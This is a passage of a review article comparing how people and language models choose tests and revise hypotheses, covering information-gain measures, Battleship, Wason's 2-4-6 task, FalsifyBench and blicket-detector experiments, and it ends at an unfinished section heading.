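# How Humans and Language Models Design Experiments and Revise Hypotheses: What Controlled Comparisons Show

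## The parts of scientific reasoning and how they are compared

Scientific reasoning means proposing explanations and gathering evidence to distinguish between them. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1960s, mostly with puzzles that need no special training, such as finding the rule behind three numbers or working out which objects switch on a machine. In recent years researchers have given the same puzzles, and harder ones like them, to language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers already use these programs to plan and run experiments. With a puzzle whose answer is known, researchers can easily check how well a program chooses its tests and whether it changes its conclusion after a contrary result.

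Scientific reasoning has several parts, and a person or a model can be good at one and poor at another, so there is no single answer to whether models do it better or worse than people.

### The inquiry cycle

In nearly all the tasks, the player starts with some candidate explanations, chooses a test, observes the result and revises the candidates accordingly. The player then either repeats the cycle or stops and answers. The hypothesis space is the set of explanations still under consideration. In the 2-4-6 task, it consists of rules that a triple of numbers might obey, and in the causal-machine tasks, it consists of the objects and combinations of objects that might switch the machine on. Players of AutumnBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar grid worlds, get no list of candidates and have to come up with their own.

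*Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (Klahr and Dunbar, 1988) described the cycle as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. In one of its studies, people tried to think of the rule before running any experiments. Those who failed to think of the right rule beforehand found it only by generalising from their results. The cycle can therefore start with a hypothesis that suggests a test or with puzzling results that suggest a hypothesis. In a later account, Klahr gave each space its own accumulated knowledge and its own rules of thumb for narrowing the search, which is some reason to expect that skill at searching one space may not carry over to the other.

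A test is also positive or negative depending on what the player's current hypothesis predicts, regardless of the result. A positive test tries a case that the hypothesis predicts will fit the rule, and a negative test tries one that it predicts will not. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) presents a rule-discovery game built for language models. In one game, the player saw a bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and the hidden rule was "animals". A player who suspects "vertebrates" makes a positive test by proposing three more vertebrates, and a negative test by proposing, say, three insects.

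An intervention is an action that changes a system to see what happens, such as putting two objects on the machine together. Many informative tests are not interventions. For example, asking whether a ship lies in row B does not change the board. Belief revision is a change in which hypothesis the player holds, or how strongly, in response to evidence.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For games with many turns, researchers run a model as an agent, which acts, receives the result and acts again in a loop. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and supplies the model with prompts, tools and memory. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's stated reasoning, actions and observations.

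It matters whether a score measures the model alone or the model plus its scaffold. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against human cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluating the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and a bare model does not represent what people will use. They concede that the same model will then look more intelligent inside a better scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

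### How much a test can teach

A player can work out how much a test is likely to teach before running it. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that a test promises before anyone sees its result. The calculation comes from statistics, where it helps researchers to plan experiments. Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, review its second career as a theory of how ordinary people ask questions. It needs a list of hypotheses with a probability for each, and a prediction of what the test would show under each of them. The measure of uncertainty is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities:

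ent(H) = −Σₕ P(h) log₂ P(h)

Bayes' rule supplies the new probabilities after each possible answer *a*, namely P(h | a) = P(h) P(a | h) / P(a). The expected gain from a question Q is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(Q) = ent(H) − Σₐ P(a) ent(H | a)

Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The information a yes-or-no test is expected to provide depends on how many of them predict "yes" and how many predict "no".

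| How the hypotheses divide | What remains after the answer | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | Two hypotheses, whichever answer comes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Three and one | Three (probability ¾) or one (probability ¼) | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| All four agree | Four | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The uneven test identifies the correct candidate one time in four, which yields the full 2 bits. The other three times, it eliminates only one candidate and yields 0.42 bits. A player who gets the full 2 bits looks brilliant, but nobody could tell from a single game whether the result came from luck or good judgement.

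For the same reason, the information gain expected from a test and the gain it actually produces are separate measurements, and studies report both. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) measured actual gain in its version of the causal-machine task. It counted the hypotheses consistent with the evidence before and after each test and took the logarithm of the ratio. The game starts with 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits, so a first test that leaves 8 of them yields 2 bits, even if the player had no reason to expect that result.

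Answers can also be wrong. Collaborative Battleship is a version of the board game in which a player hunting for hidden ships may ask a partner yes-or-no questions as well as shoot. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, who devised it, assumed in their scoring that one answer in ten is false. If *p* is the probability that the true answer is "yes" and ε the error rate, the formula becomes

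EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

where H_b is the entropy of a two-way outcome. At ε = 0.1 the even split falls from 1 bit to 0.53, which is the most that any question can promise, and the three-and-one split falls from 0.81 to 0.41. A question whose answer the player could already have worked out still promises nothing. Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, spent 18.5% of its questions that way and OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6%, against 2.8% for people.

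Expected information gain leaves things out, some of them deliberately. It ignores which hypothesis the player favours, so a positive test can score high or low depending on the rival hypotheses. It also ignores cost, which laboratories have to consider. The planning method in *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* therefore assigns each experiment a cost and looks for the sequence of tests with the lowest expected total cost. A more serious problem is that the formula requires a list of hypotheses. Inquiry does not always begin with one, as Coenen and colleagues point out, and sometimes nobody can compute the expected value of a question.

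### An ideal reasoner, a script and people

A model's score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the performance of an ideal reasoner, a simple scripted strategy, or people. The choice of comparison can determine whether the model appears to reason well or badly.

An ideal reasoner is a calculation of what the best player would do, and its result depends on its assumptions. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards marked A, K, 2 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Logic requires turning A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people turn A, many turn 2, and few turn 7. Coenen and colleagues describe a 1994 analysis in which Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater instead asked which card would best separate two hypotheses, that the rule holds perfectly and that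 letters and numbers are independent. They assumed that vowels and even numbers are rare. Under that assumption, turning the 2 is expected to give more information than turning the 7, so the popular choice is sensible. When a study reports that players fell short of the ideal, the finding may therefore depend on what the ideal calculation assumed.

A scripted strategy follows a short fixed rule, such as always shooting at the square most likely to be a hit. Its score shows how well a player can do without asking clever questions. Human scores show how well people actually do, which may be well below the ideal and occasionally no better than the script.

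Grand and colleagues included all of these in one study. They recorded 126 games between 42 people and ran the models on the same 18 boards. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares that the player found. A perfect score is 1.

| Player | Targeting score | Shots per game | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.367 | 30.4 | 14.9 |
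| Script that never asks a question | 0.614 | 28.8 | 0 |
| People | 0.615 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o with added Bayesian calculation | 0.782 | 20.1 | 15.0 |

GPT-5, the strongest unaided model in the study, comfortably beat people but fell short of the Bayesian calculation. People's questions averaged 0.35 bits, well below the ceiling of 0.53. Reports that "models are not optimal" and that "models outperform humans" could therefore both describe this table.

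Human pairs who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), so the tie between people and the script does not show that people's questions were useless. The script follows a simple rule, but it has the advantage of checking every shot against a sample of the roughly one billion possible boards, which no person can do in their head. The Bayesian calculation in the last row looks only one step ahead, because planning further quickly becomes intractable, so the best achievable score may be somewhat higher than 0.782.

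### What a fair comparison holds equal

Burnell and colleagues want models and people to have the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools when they are compared. For discovery tasks, one would also match the number of actions, the time and the memory available, and give both some reason to try hard.

Battleship nearly meets the conditions on that list. Both sides could ask at most 15 questions and fire at most 40 shots, but their incentives differed. People earned a bonus for accurate targeting, whereas the models were only instructed to find the ships efficiently, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of a bonus would be for a model. People's partners answered 92.5% of questions correctly. The models' partner was always GPT-5, which wrote small programs to compute its answers and scored 94.0% on the same set of questions. The models received the board as an array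 of numbers because models that take images as input had handled such grids badly in earlier tests. Each prompt also contained the full history of the game, so a model never had to remember an answer the way a person does.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes a distinction from developmental psychology that can help in judging whether these differences are unfair. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know something about gravity, but their poor motor control hides this when they drop toys with no apparent concern for it. A machine can fail a test for equally superficial reasons.

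His remedies come from research on image recognition but apply easily here. One is to give the machine and people the same limits, whether those limits are originally human or machine. For example, image classifiers that had no way to answer "none of these" had confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as "crossword puzzle" and the like, which seemed a very unhuman mistake. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifier's own labels, people tended to pick the same ones more often than chance would predict. It is sometimes better to give each side a different version of the task that suits it, much as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. On this view, the array of numbers in Battleship is a reasonable accommodation, because a picture would have tested the models' ability to recognize images.

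Differences in test conditions don't explain every failure. Firestone also describes nine image-recognition networks that learned to judge whether one shape encloses another but stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes are the same. He could find no difference in the test conditions that would explain this gap, and he takes it to be real. A difference that remains after adjusting for test conditions deserves more weight than one that nobody has checked in this way.

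Comparisons can also be skewed because a model may have seen the puzzle in training. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items for this reason. Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories of things because models had very probably read about the original. People can bring prior knowledge too. Samiei and colleagues renamed the "blickets" of the standard causal-machine task "nexioms" and excluded four participants who had previous experience. Renaming seems likely to help less with a model that has read many descriptions of the same design.

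Comparisons between models can also be unequal. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' game, each model played against a second copy of itself, which judged whether the proposed items fitted the rule. A model with a poor grasp of the categories therefore also had worse evidence to reason from. This made it necessary to check the judgements, and when the team checked samples by hand, they found no credible effect of the errors on which models won.

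The number of games also matters, because models give varying answers to the same prompt. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary widely between repeated runs of a complex task. Samiei and colleagues gave each model 24 games per type of rule. GPT-5 fully solved 22 games of the harder type, in which the machine needs all the right objects together. If the 24 games were independent, a 95% interval around that result would run from about 74% to 98%. They were not fully independent, because the team used six arrangements of objects four times each. The team also set the randomness of the models' output to zero, so the repeats probably added little information.

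The same study shows how much a verdict can depend on the human baseline, the score against which researchers compare a model. Of the 51 adults given the harder rule, 34 (67%) solved it fully. GPT-5 did better, at 92%, while the other five models did worse, ranging from 15 of 24 for GPT-5-mini to 1 of 24 for DeepSeek's plain chat model. Samiei and colleagues nevertheless report that even strong models generally remain below top human performance. Their "top humans" are participants who achieved perfect accuracy, so a model can at best tie with them, even if it outscores the average adult. The average adult seems the better baseline for a claim about people in general.

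The best performers can be useful for showing what is humanly possible, but small samples measure them badly. Burnell and colleagues propose the median and the 99th percentile as reference points and are wary of the maximum, because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. With 51 people, even the 99th percentile is little more than a guess based on the best one or two. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to score machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. According to the paper, critics scrutinise the machine's score but think far less about which humans they compare it with.

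The makeup of the human sample matters as much as the choice of which participants to count. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Samiei and colleagues recruited people aged 22 to 35 online. Bertolazzi and colleagues had no human players, so any comparison with people has to rely on older experiments that used different material.

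Better reporting would let readers judge these things for themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also recommends that developers list any differences between the human and machine tests, justify any unusual summary score, and explain why if they have no human baseline. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, that claims about an algorithm's success depend on measuring human performance rigorously.

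### Measuring the score and the process separately

Two players can reach the same answer, one through good tests and the other by luck, and two players with the same evidence can draw different conclusions from it. Neither difference can be identified from a final score alone. In a study of the game Battleship, Grand and colleagues had Llama-4-Scout propose several questions each turn and used a program to select the one with the highest expected information gain. The average gain per question nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but the targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When the model instead asked its own mediocre questions and the program chose the shots, the score rose to 0.685. The model's main weakness was evidently in using what it had learned, and a study that measured only the questions, or only the final score, would have missed it.

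Experiments on people use yoked controls for the same purpose. A yoked control is a participant who sees exactly the evidence that another participant generated. Because the evidence is identical, any difference in their conclusions must come from something other than the quality of the tests. Comparing the two shows what a learner gains from choosing their own tests.

The safest evidence of a player's reasoning process is what the player did. Every question in Battleship translates into a small program, so Grand and colleagues could compute its value without asking the player what it was for. Whether a test is positive or negative is harder to score from actions alone, because it depends on which hypothesis the player holds. Bertolazzi and colleagues had each model write down its current hypothesis and a reason for its choice before proposing a test.

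That is a sensible solution, but the written hypothesis is itself part of the model's output and may not have determined the choice of test. A model might write "vertebrates" because a player in such a game is supposed to write something, and pick the three items on other grounds. The statements in this study do seem to carry information, since models that declared more positive tests also solved fewer games. But this doesn't show that the stated hypothesis caused the test. Showing that would require altering the statement and checking whether the next test changes with it.

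The caution applies to traces in general, including those from people. Oaksford and Chater thought that people's card choices might fit their calculation because of innate constraints or learning, without people doing anything like the calculation. Grand and colleagues faced a similar puzzle with GPT-5. When they had the program choose GPT-5's questions and shots, its score rose only from 0.716 to 0.722, although the same change had greatly improved the weaker models. They infer that GPT-5 may already use effective versions of those strategies internally. This inference doesn't rely on what GPT-5 wrote about its reasoning, but the result would also fit a model that plays well by quite different means.

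## Choosing tests that could refute the current hypothesis

Outside games like Battleship, investigators seldom have a full list of hypotheses. They usually have one favoured explanation, so in practice they need to ask whether their planned test could prove it wrong.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have studied this mainly with a game that Peter Wason introduced in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). He told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Participants wrote down a reason for each triple, and the experimenter said whether the triple fitted the rule. They could announce a rule at any time, and if it was wrong they continued until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues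 describe this procedure in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) and gave a similar game to language models.

Suppose a player guesses "even numbers rising by two", tries 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, gets a yes each time, and feels surer. Both the guess and the true rule predict a yes for these triples, so the expected information gain for choosing between the two is 0 bits. If the player instead tries 1-2-3, the guess predicts a no but the experimenter answers yes, so the player has to give up the guess after a single test.

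The triple 8-10-12 can eliminate some rules, such as "the third number is the sum of the first two", which also fits the opening example. But it can't show that the true rule covers every triple the player's guess covers and others as well.

Six of the 29 participants in Wason's study (21%) announced the correct rule at their first attempt, and a total of 21 (72%) eventually found it. The six who were right first time averaged 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, while those whose first announcement was wrong averaged 0.24. Within the second group, people who found the rule at their second announcement averaged 0.50 and the others 0.19.

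The study was small. A 95% interval around that 21% runs from roughly 10% to 38%, and the figure of 1.79 describes six people. The correlation also doesn't show that negative tests caused the success. Someone who has several rival rules in mind will probably propose more unusual triples and be slower to announce the first rule that fits, so having more ideas might explain both the negative tests and the success.

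### When a positive test can refute a guess

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of an irrational preference for agreement. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that the usefulness of a positive test depends on how the player's guess relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues built their animal-and-object guessing game around this analysis and worked through the possible relations. Number triples can illustrate them:

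| The guess is... | Example | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the rule | Guess: even numbers rising by two. Rule: increasing | Always gets a yes, so never refutes | Refutes if the answer is yes (1-2-3) |
| Broader than the rule | Guess: increasing. Rule: even numbers rising by two | Refutes if the answer is no (1-2-3) | Always gets a no, so never refutes |
| Overlapping with the rule | Guess: all even. Rule: increasing | Refutes if the answer is no (6-4-2) | Refutes if the answer is yes (1-2-3) |
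| Disjoint from the rule | Guess: decreasing. Rule: increasing | Always refutes (6-4-2) | Refutes if the answer is yes (1-2-3) |

A careful player of this game should never hold a guess that shares no cases with the true rule. The opening example fits the true rule, so any guess that also fits the example shares at least that case with the rule.

Wason's game belongs in the top row, because 2-4-6 tends to lead people to guesses that are too narrow. Negative tests are indispensable only in that row, and even there most of them fail to refute the guess. The triple 3-2-1, for example, gets a no, as the guess predicted. About one in six random triples of different numbers is increasing, so a player who chose negative tests at random would refute the guess about once in six tries.

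When a rule fits few of the possible cases, a positive test (a case the guess covers) is usually more likely to refute a wrong guess than a negative test (a case it doesn't cover). Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases, the rule fits 10 of them, and the guess covers 10, of which 5 are right. A random positive test has a 50% chance of refuting the guess, while a random negative test has 5 chances in 990, or about 0.5%. Similarly, a chemist who suspects that one family of compounds kills a bacterium does better to test members of that family than random compounds from outside it. A high share of positive tests is therefore a fault only when the guess is likely to be too narrow. Studies of language models often call a high share "confirmation bias" regardless of how the guess relates to the rule.

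### Early trials with language models

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model started with no examples, could test up to 30 triples, and then had one guess. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules (28%). Some models settled on a plausible rule and kept testing triples that fit it, as Wason's participants had. Others made more basic mistakes. For example, DeepSeek's v2.5 chat model used almost 10 of its 27 tests per rule on triples it had already tried, although the prompt stated that the answers would never change.

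*Numberwang*, a small pilot experiment from January 2025, used lists of whole numbers and supplied three examples that fit the rule at the start. The 11 models could test five lists a round for up to 19 rounds. On average, they found 11% of the 10 rules. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and the other nine found one or none. The prompt had explicitly told the models to falsify their hypotheses and avoid confirmation bias. Even so, the experimenters judged that models failed mainly because they did not do this, apart from the quarter of cases in which a model could not produce its answer in the required format.

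For comparison, the experimenters noted that only about 20% of people had solved Wason's problem, a figure that counts only first announcements. Using that figure is reasonable because their models also had only one final answer, but Wason's participants faced a single rule behind a misleading example. The experimenters also played four rounds against each other and solved all four in 2 to 11 turns, though they warn that this was informal.

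Developers have long since replaced the models in both trials, so the scores are now of historical interest. WILT also included an experiment that separated choosing tests from interpreting them, which is relevant to the newer results.

### What changes when a model reasons first

Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 test games in April 2026, using 16 hidden rules and 20 opening triples. Each opening triple fitted four of the rules and was used in four games, each with a different one of those rules as the answer. The model alternated between stating its best guess and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. Nobody told it whether a guess was right, and it won if any of its guesses matched the rule. To score the tests, the team had a language model turn each guess into a short program and ran the program on the next triple. One author checked 200 of these results by hand and found 197 correct.

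The paper counts eleven models, but three of them are Qwen3 models that appear twice, with their reasoning mode off and on. These are the results without any added advice on how to test:

| Model | Reasoning | Success | Right at first guess, before any test | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
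| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | On | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | On | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

Every model ran more positive tests than negative ones, but the models differed widely in how much they gained from testing. GPT-4o gained nothing, because all of its wins came before its first test. Each opening triple was used for four different rules, so a guess made before any test can be right in at most a quarter of the games on average. Qwen3-32B without reasoning came close to that limit, and testing added only 10 percentage points to its win rate. Gemini-2.5-Pro won 9% of its games before testing and another 64% after testing.

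The Qwen3 pairs are the cleanest comparison in the study because each pair tests the same model with and without reasoning. At all three sizes, reasoning raised success while the ratio of negative to positive tests fell. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from reduced confirmation bias. The first-guess figures strengthen their case. For Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised the share of games won through testing from 10% to 26%, although the model ran fewer tests that contradicted its guess. It must have made better use of the answers or chosen better tests of either kind.

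The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. With reasoning mode off, the Qwen3 models wrote only about eight tokens (word fragments) per turn, just the line that the format required. That left no room to work anything out, so the study compares reasoning with answering immediately.

Models that ran a larger share of negative tests also tended to do better. Jhaveri and colleagues found significant correlations both among models with reasoning and among those without, though they included runs in which a prompt urged the model to look for counterexamples. In the unprompted runs alone, the rank correlation is about 0.7 for the six with reasoning and 0.8 for the five without. It drops to about 0.1 when all eleven are ranked together, because several runs with reasoning were fairly successful despite very few negative tests. Eleven data points are too few for a firm conclusion,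 but the share of negative tests seems to be a poor way to predict which of two models will do better if only one of them reasons.

To compute the ratio, the study pools the tests from all games, counting every test in a lost game but only those up to the first correct guess in a won game. This is a problem because the reported figures then mostly describe how models behave in games they lose. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a ratio of 0.85 in the games it won and 0.56 in those it lost, as expected if negative tests help. For the two smaller Qwen3 models with reasoning, the ratio was lower in won games than in lost ones (0.10 against 0.15, and 0.13 against 0.19).

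Jhaveri and colleagues answer Klayman and Ha's objection by saying that their rules are generally broad, but the test set includes narrow rules such as "all prime numbers", "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1". If the opening triple is 97-67-37, the rule is "all prime" and the player guesses "all positive", the guess is too broad and the positive test 4-6-8 refutes it. All six reasoning runs did best on the group of rules that contains these narrow ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro found 92% of the rules in that group but only 40% of the rules about plus and minus signs. Positive tests may have helped the models reject guesses that were too broad, but the models also ran relatively many negative tests on those rules, and some patterns, such as a row of final 1s, may be easy to notice.

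A side experiment suggests a different reason why models test so narrowly, which is that they don't have a set of alternative rules to compare. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of 12 rules that fitted the opening triple and told them that all were equally likely. With only four tests and five guesses, the models won between 69% and 79% of games. Five different guesses from the list would win 42% of games without any testing. The models' ratio of negative to positive tests was between 0.55 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 without a list.

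People may behave similarly. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy in the 2-4-6 task, where they also had to come up with the hypotheses. So a player who runs only positive tests may have no alternative in mind that would suggest a different test, rather than being reluctant to be proved wrong. The evidence for this explanation in models is only suggestive, because the games with a list were also much shorter.

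### A game that punishes positive testing

In FalsifyBench (Bertolazzi and colleagues, June 2026), 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns in which they had to guess a hidden category. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Each game opened with three examples from a subcategory of the hidden one, such as vertebrates when the answer was "animals", so that the player's guess would usually be too narrow. After each guess, the player learned whether it was right.

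GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the others without reasoning won between 33% and 35%. The smallest models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, used reasoning but won only 21% and 12%, fewer than any model without it. GPT-5.2-Chat ran positive tests 27% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78.

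The difference also appears within single models. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in games it won and 50% in games it lost. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the shares were 17% and 53%. This is better evidence than the comparison between models, because size and training are the same. It still isn't proof, since a hard game could lead to both more positive tests and more losses. Games in which the hidden category was "artifact" had the highest share of positive tests and by far the lowest success rate, probably because artifacts are so varied.

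The labels may also be unreliable. The copy of the model that judged the items also labelled each test as positive or negative, by inferring from the player's stated reasoning which answer the player expected. The hand checks of its other judgements did not cover these labels. Running the guess as a program, as Jhaveri and colleagues did, is more objective but would be hard to apply to categories such as "food".

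Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how each stated hypothesis related to the hidden category, to find out when negative tests were needed. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so the design worked as intended most of the time. GPT-5.2-Chat was the exception, with more hypotheses that partly overlapped with the category, and a positive test can refute those.

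The team then calculated how often a test refuted the current hypothesis. The share ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with positive testing was −0.94. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because no positive test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. Both GPT-OSS models refuted their hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat, which did so in about 50% of tests, but GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games. Winning also requires a player to think of a better hypothesis after rejecting one.

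Most models had partly overlapping hypotheses more often in the games they lost than in those they won. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the difference was 27 percentage points. In lost games, the models also shifted towards hypotheses about the spelling or sound of the words, such as that all the words contained a certain letter. GPT-5.2-Chat had at least one such hypothesis in 92% of the games it lost.

One of those games began with a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and the hidden category was "artifact". GPT-5.2-Chat's early tests were excellent and showed that capacitors, gears and pulleys fitted but happiness and freedom did not. It guessed "tangible physical objects", which was wrong, and then considered whether the words had two syllables. By the tenth turn it had found that a set of natural objects (rock, tree, river) did not fit, and it guessed "man-made components of engineered systems",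 which is very close. It then proposed that the words contained the letter "o", based on "chair, car, computer", instead of widening its guess to man-made things in general. Later it guessed "countable nouns", although it had found four turns earlier that cat, dog and bird did not fit. It lost after using all 20 turns, even though nine of its 14 tests had been negative.

### Two explanations of the advantage from reasoning

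Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the primary driver of success, and the best reasoning models in their study used it heavily. In Jhaveri and colleagues' games, the Qwen3 models used it less when they reasoned but won more often. These findings can both hold because the studies compare different things.

FalsifyBench compares separate models, which differ in size, training and release date as well as in whether they reason. A more capable model might both run more negative tests and think of better hypotheses, so the correlation between negative testing and success may partly reflect the better hypotheses. The Qwen3 comparison changes only the reasoning mode, so it is better evidence of what reasoning does. However, it covers only one family of models, and negative tests were less often essential in its games.

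WILT's test-swapping experiment adds some support for the view that reasoning mainly improves the use of evidence. As in the yoked design from human experiments, Banatt and colleagues took the triples and answers that one model had collected, removed its comments and asked another model to name the rule in a single attempt. The early reasoning model o1-mini was good at inferring rules but poor at collecting evidence for them. It found 19 of the 50 rules from tests chosen by a version of GPT-4o, compared with 13 when it played the whole game itself and stopped after about 12 of the 30 tests allowed per rule.

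On balance, the controlled evidence better fits Jhaveri and colleagues' account, in which reasoning helps a model find a rule that explains the answers but does not by itself make the model seek refutation. In FalsifyBench, the models that win when the first guess is too narrow are those that do both. It is less clear why the stronger reasoning models there used negative tests so often. Their training may have taught them to, or they may have thought of more alternatives and needed negative tests to choose among them. Swapping tests between the FalsifyBench players would help show how much of their success came from the tests themselves.

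### How far the results allow a comparison with people

Neither Bertolazzi and colleagues nor Jhaveri and colleagues tested human players, so any comparison with people has to use Wason's 29 participants, who played a rather different game.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's 73% success rate is not directly comparable to the 72% of Wason's participants who eventually found the rule, because the tasks differed. The participants faced one rule behind an example that invites the wrong guess, whereas Gemini faced 16 rules, some of them easy to spot. The participants also learned when a rule they announced was wrong and could give up, while Gemini got no such feedback and, like every model, had to keep going. Some of these differences favour the people and others the model, and the net effect can't be worked out from the published numbers.

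The ratios are also hard to compare, because Wason's are averages over individuals, while the models' pool all their tests and give most weight to lost games. Unprompted models ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, all well below the average of 1.79 for the six people who were right first time, and three fell below the average of 0.24 for the other participants. The safest reading is that the models Jhaveri and colleagues tested shared the habit Wason saw in most of his participants. Finding out whether it was stronger or weaker in the models would require people to play the same games. Both teams have released their games, so the experiment would not be expensive.

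## Finding causes by intervening

People and language models have been tested on the same causal machines, so their results can be compared directly, without relying on a different experiment from 1960. The player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it switches on, and has to work out which objects cause it to do so and how they combine.

### The blicket detector

Psychologists call the machine a blicket detector and the objects that switch it on "blickets". An object's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes one of the original studies, in which young children saw that object A switched the machine on by itself and object B did not. The two together then switched it on twice. The children said that A was a blicket and B was not, although the machine had been on two of the three times B was on it.

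Later versions also hid the rule. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one blicket is enough to activate the machine, as either an intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the blickets must be on the machine together, as a microwave needs both the plug and the button. An object that does nothing by itself can't be a blicket under the OR rule, but it could be one under the AND rule, because no object works alone when the machine has two or more blickets.

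### Children and adults given the same evidence

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) showed participants a machine that followed one of the two rules, then introduced three new objects, D, E and F. The machine stayed off when D was tried alone three times and E alone once, but D and F together switched it on twice. Only F is a blicket if the machine follows an OR rule, but D must be one too if it follows an AND rule, so participants' judgments about D show which rule they carried over from the demonstration.

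After an AND demonstration, four-year-olds called D a blicket in 66% of their judgements and undergraduates in 24%. In a second experiment with slightly different evidence, 23 of 25 children (92%) and 7 of 28 adults (25%) called D a blicket. When asked which objects they would use to switch the machine on, 21 of the 25 children chose several, while 18 of the 28 adults chose just one.

Small children may tend to say yes. They also called E a blicket 68% of the time after the AND demonstration, compared with 11% for adults, though nothing they had seen showed whether it was one. A tendency to say yes is a weaker explanation for their choice of objects, because no child chose several objects after an OR demonstration. The children also did not start out expecting AND rules. Only 42% called D a blicket without a demonstration, so the demonstration changed the children's answers a lot and hardly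 changed the adults'.

The final events fit either rule, so the adults were not making a logical error. But the adults had just watched two objects fail to activate this machine separately and then activate it together, which can't happen with a reliable OR machine. They may have thought the machine was unreliable, or treated the demonstration as a fluke. They also answered on paper in groups, for course credit, whereas each child sat with an experimenter. Inattention probably isn't the main reason, because after the OR demonstration only 11% of the adults wrongly called D a blicket, compared with 32% of the children.

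Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, extended the comparison to the ages between preschool and adulthood. They suggest that flexibility may change when children enter middle childhood and again in adolescence, in ways that differ between domains. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (2015) gives two explanations for younger learners' flexibility. One is that people become less open to new ideas as they learn more, and the other is that young minds are naturally more exploratory and therefore less efficient. The first has a fairly direct analogue in language models, which have learned from a great deal of text in which a single cause is enough to produce an effect.

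### Children choosing their own tests

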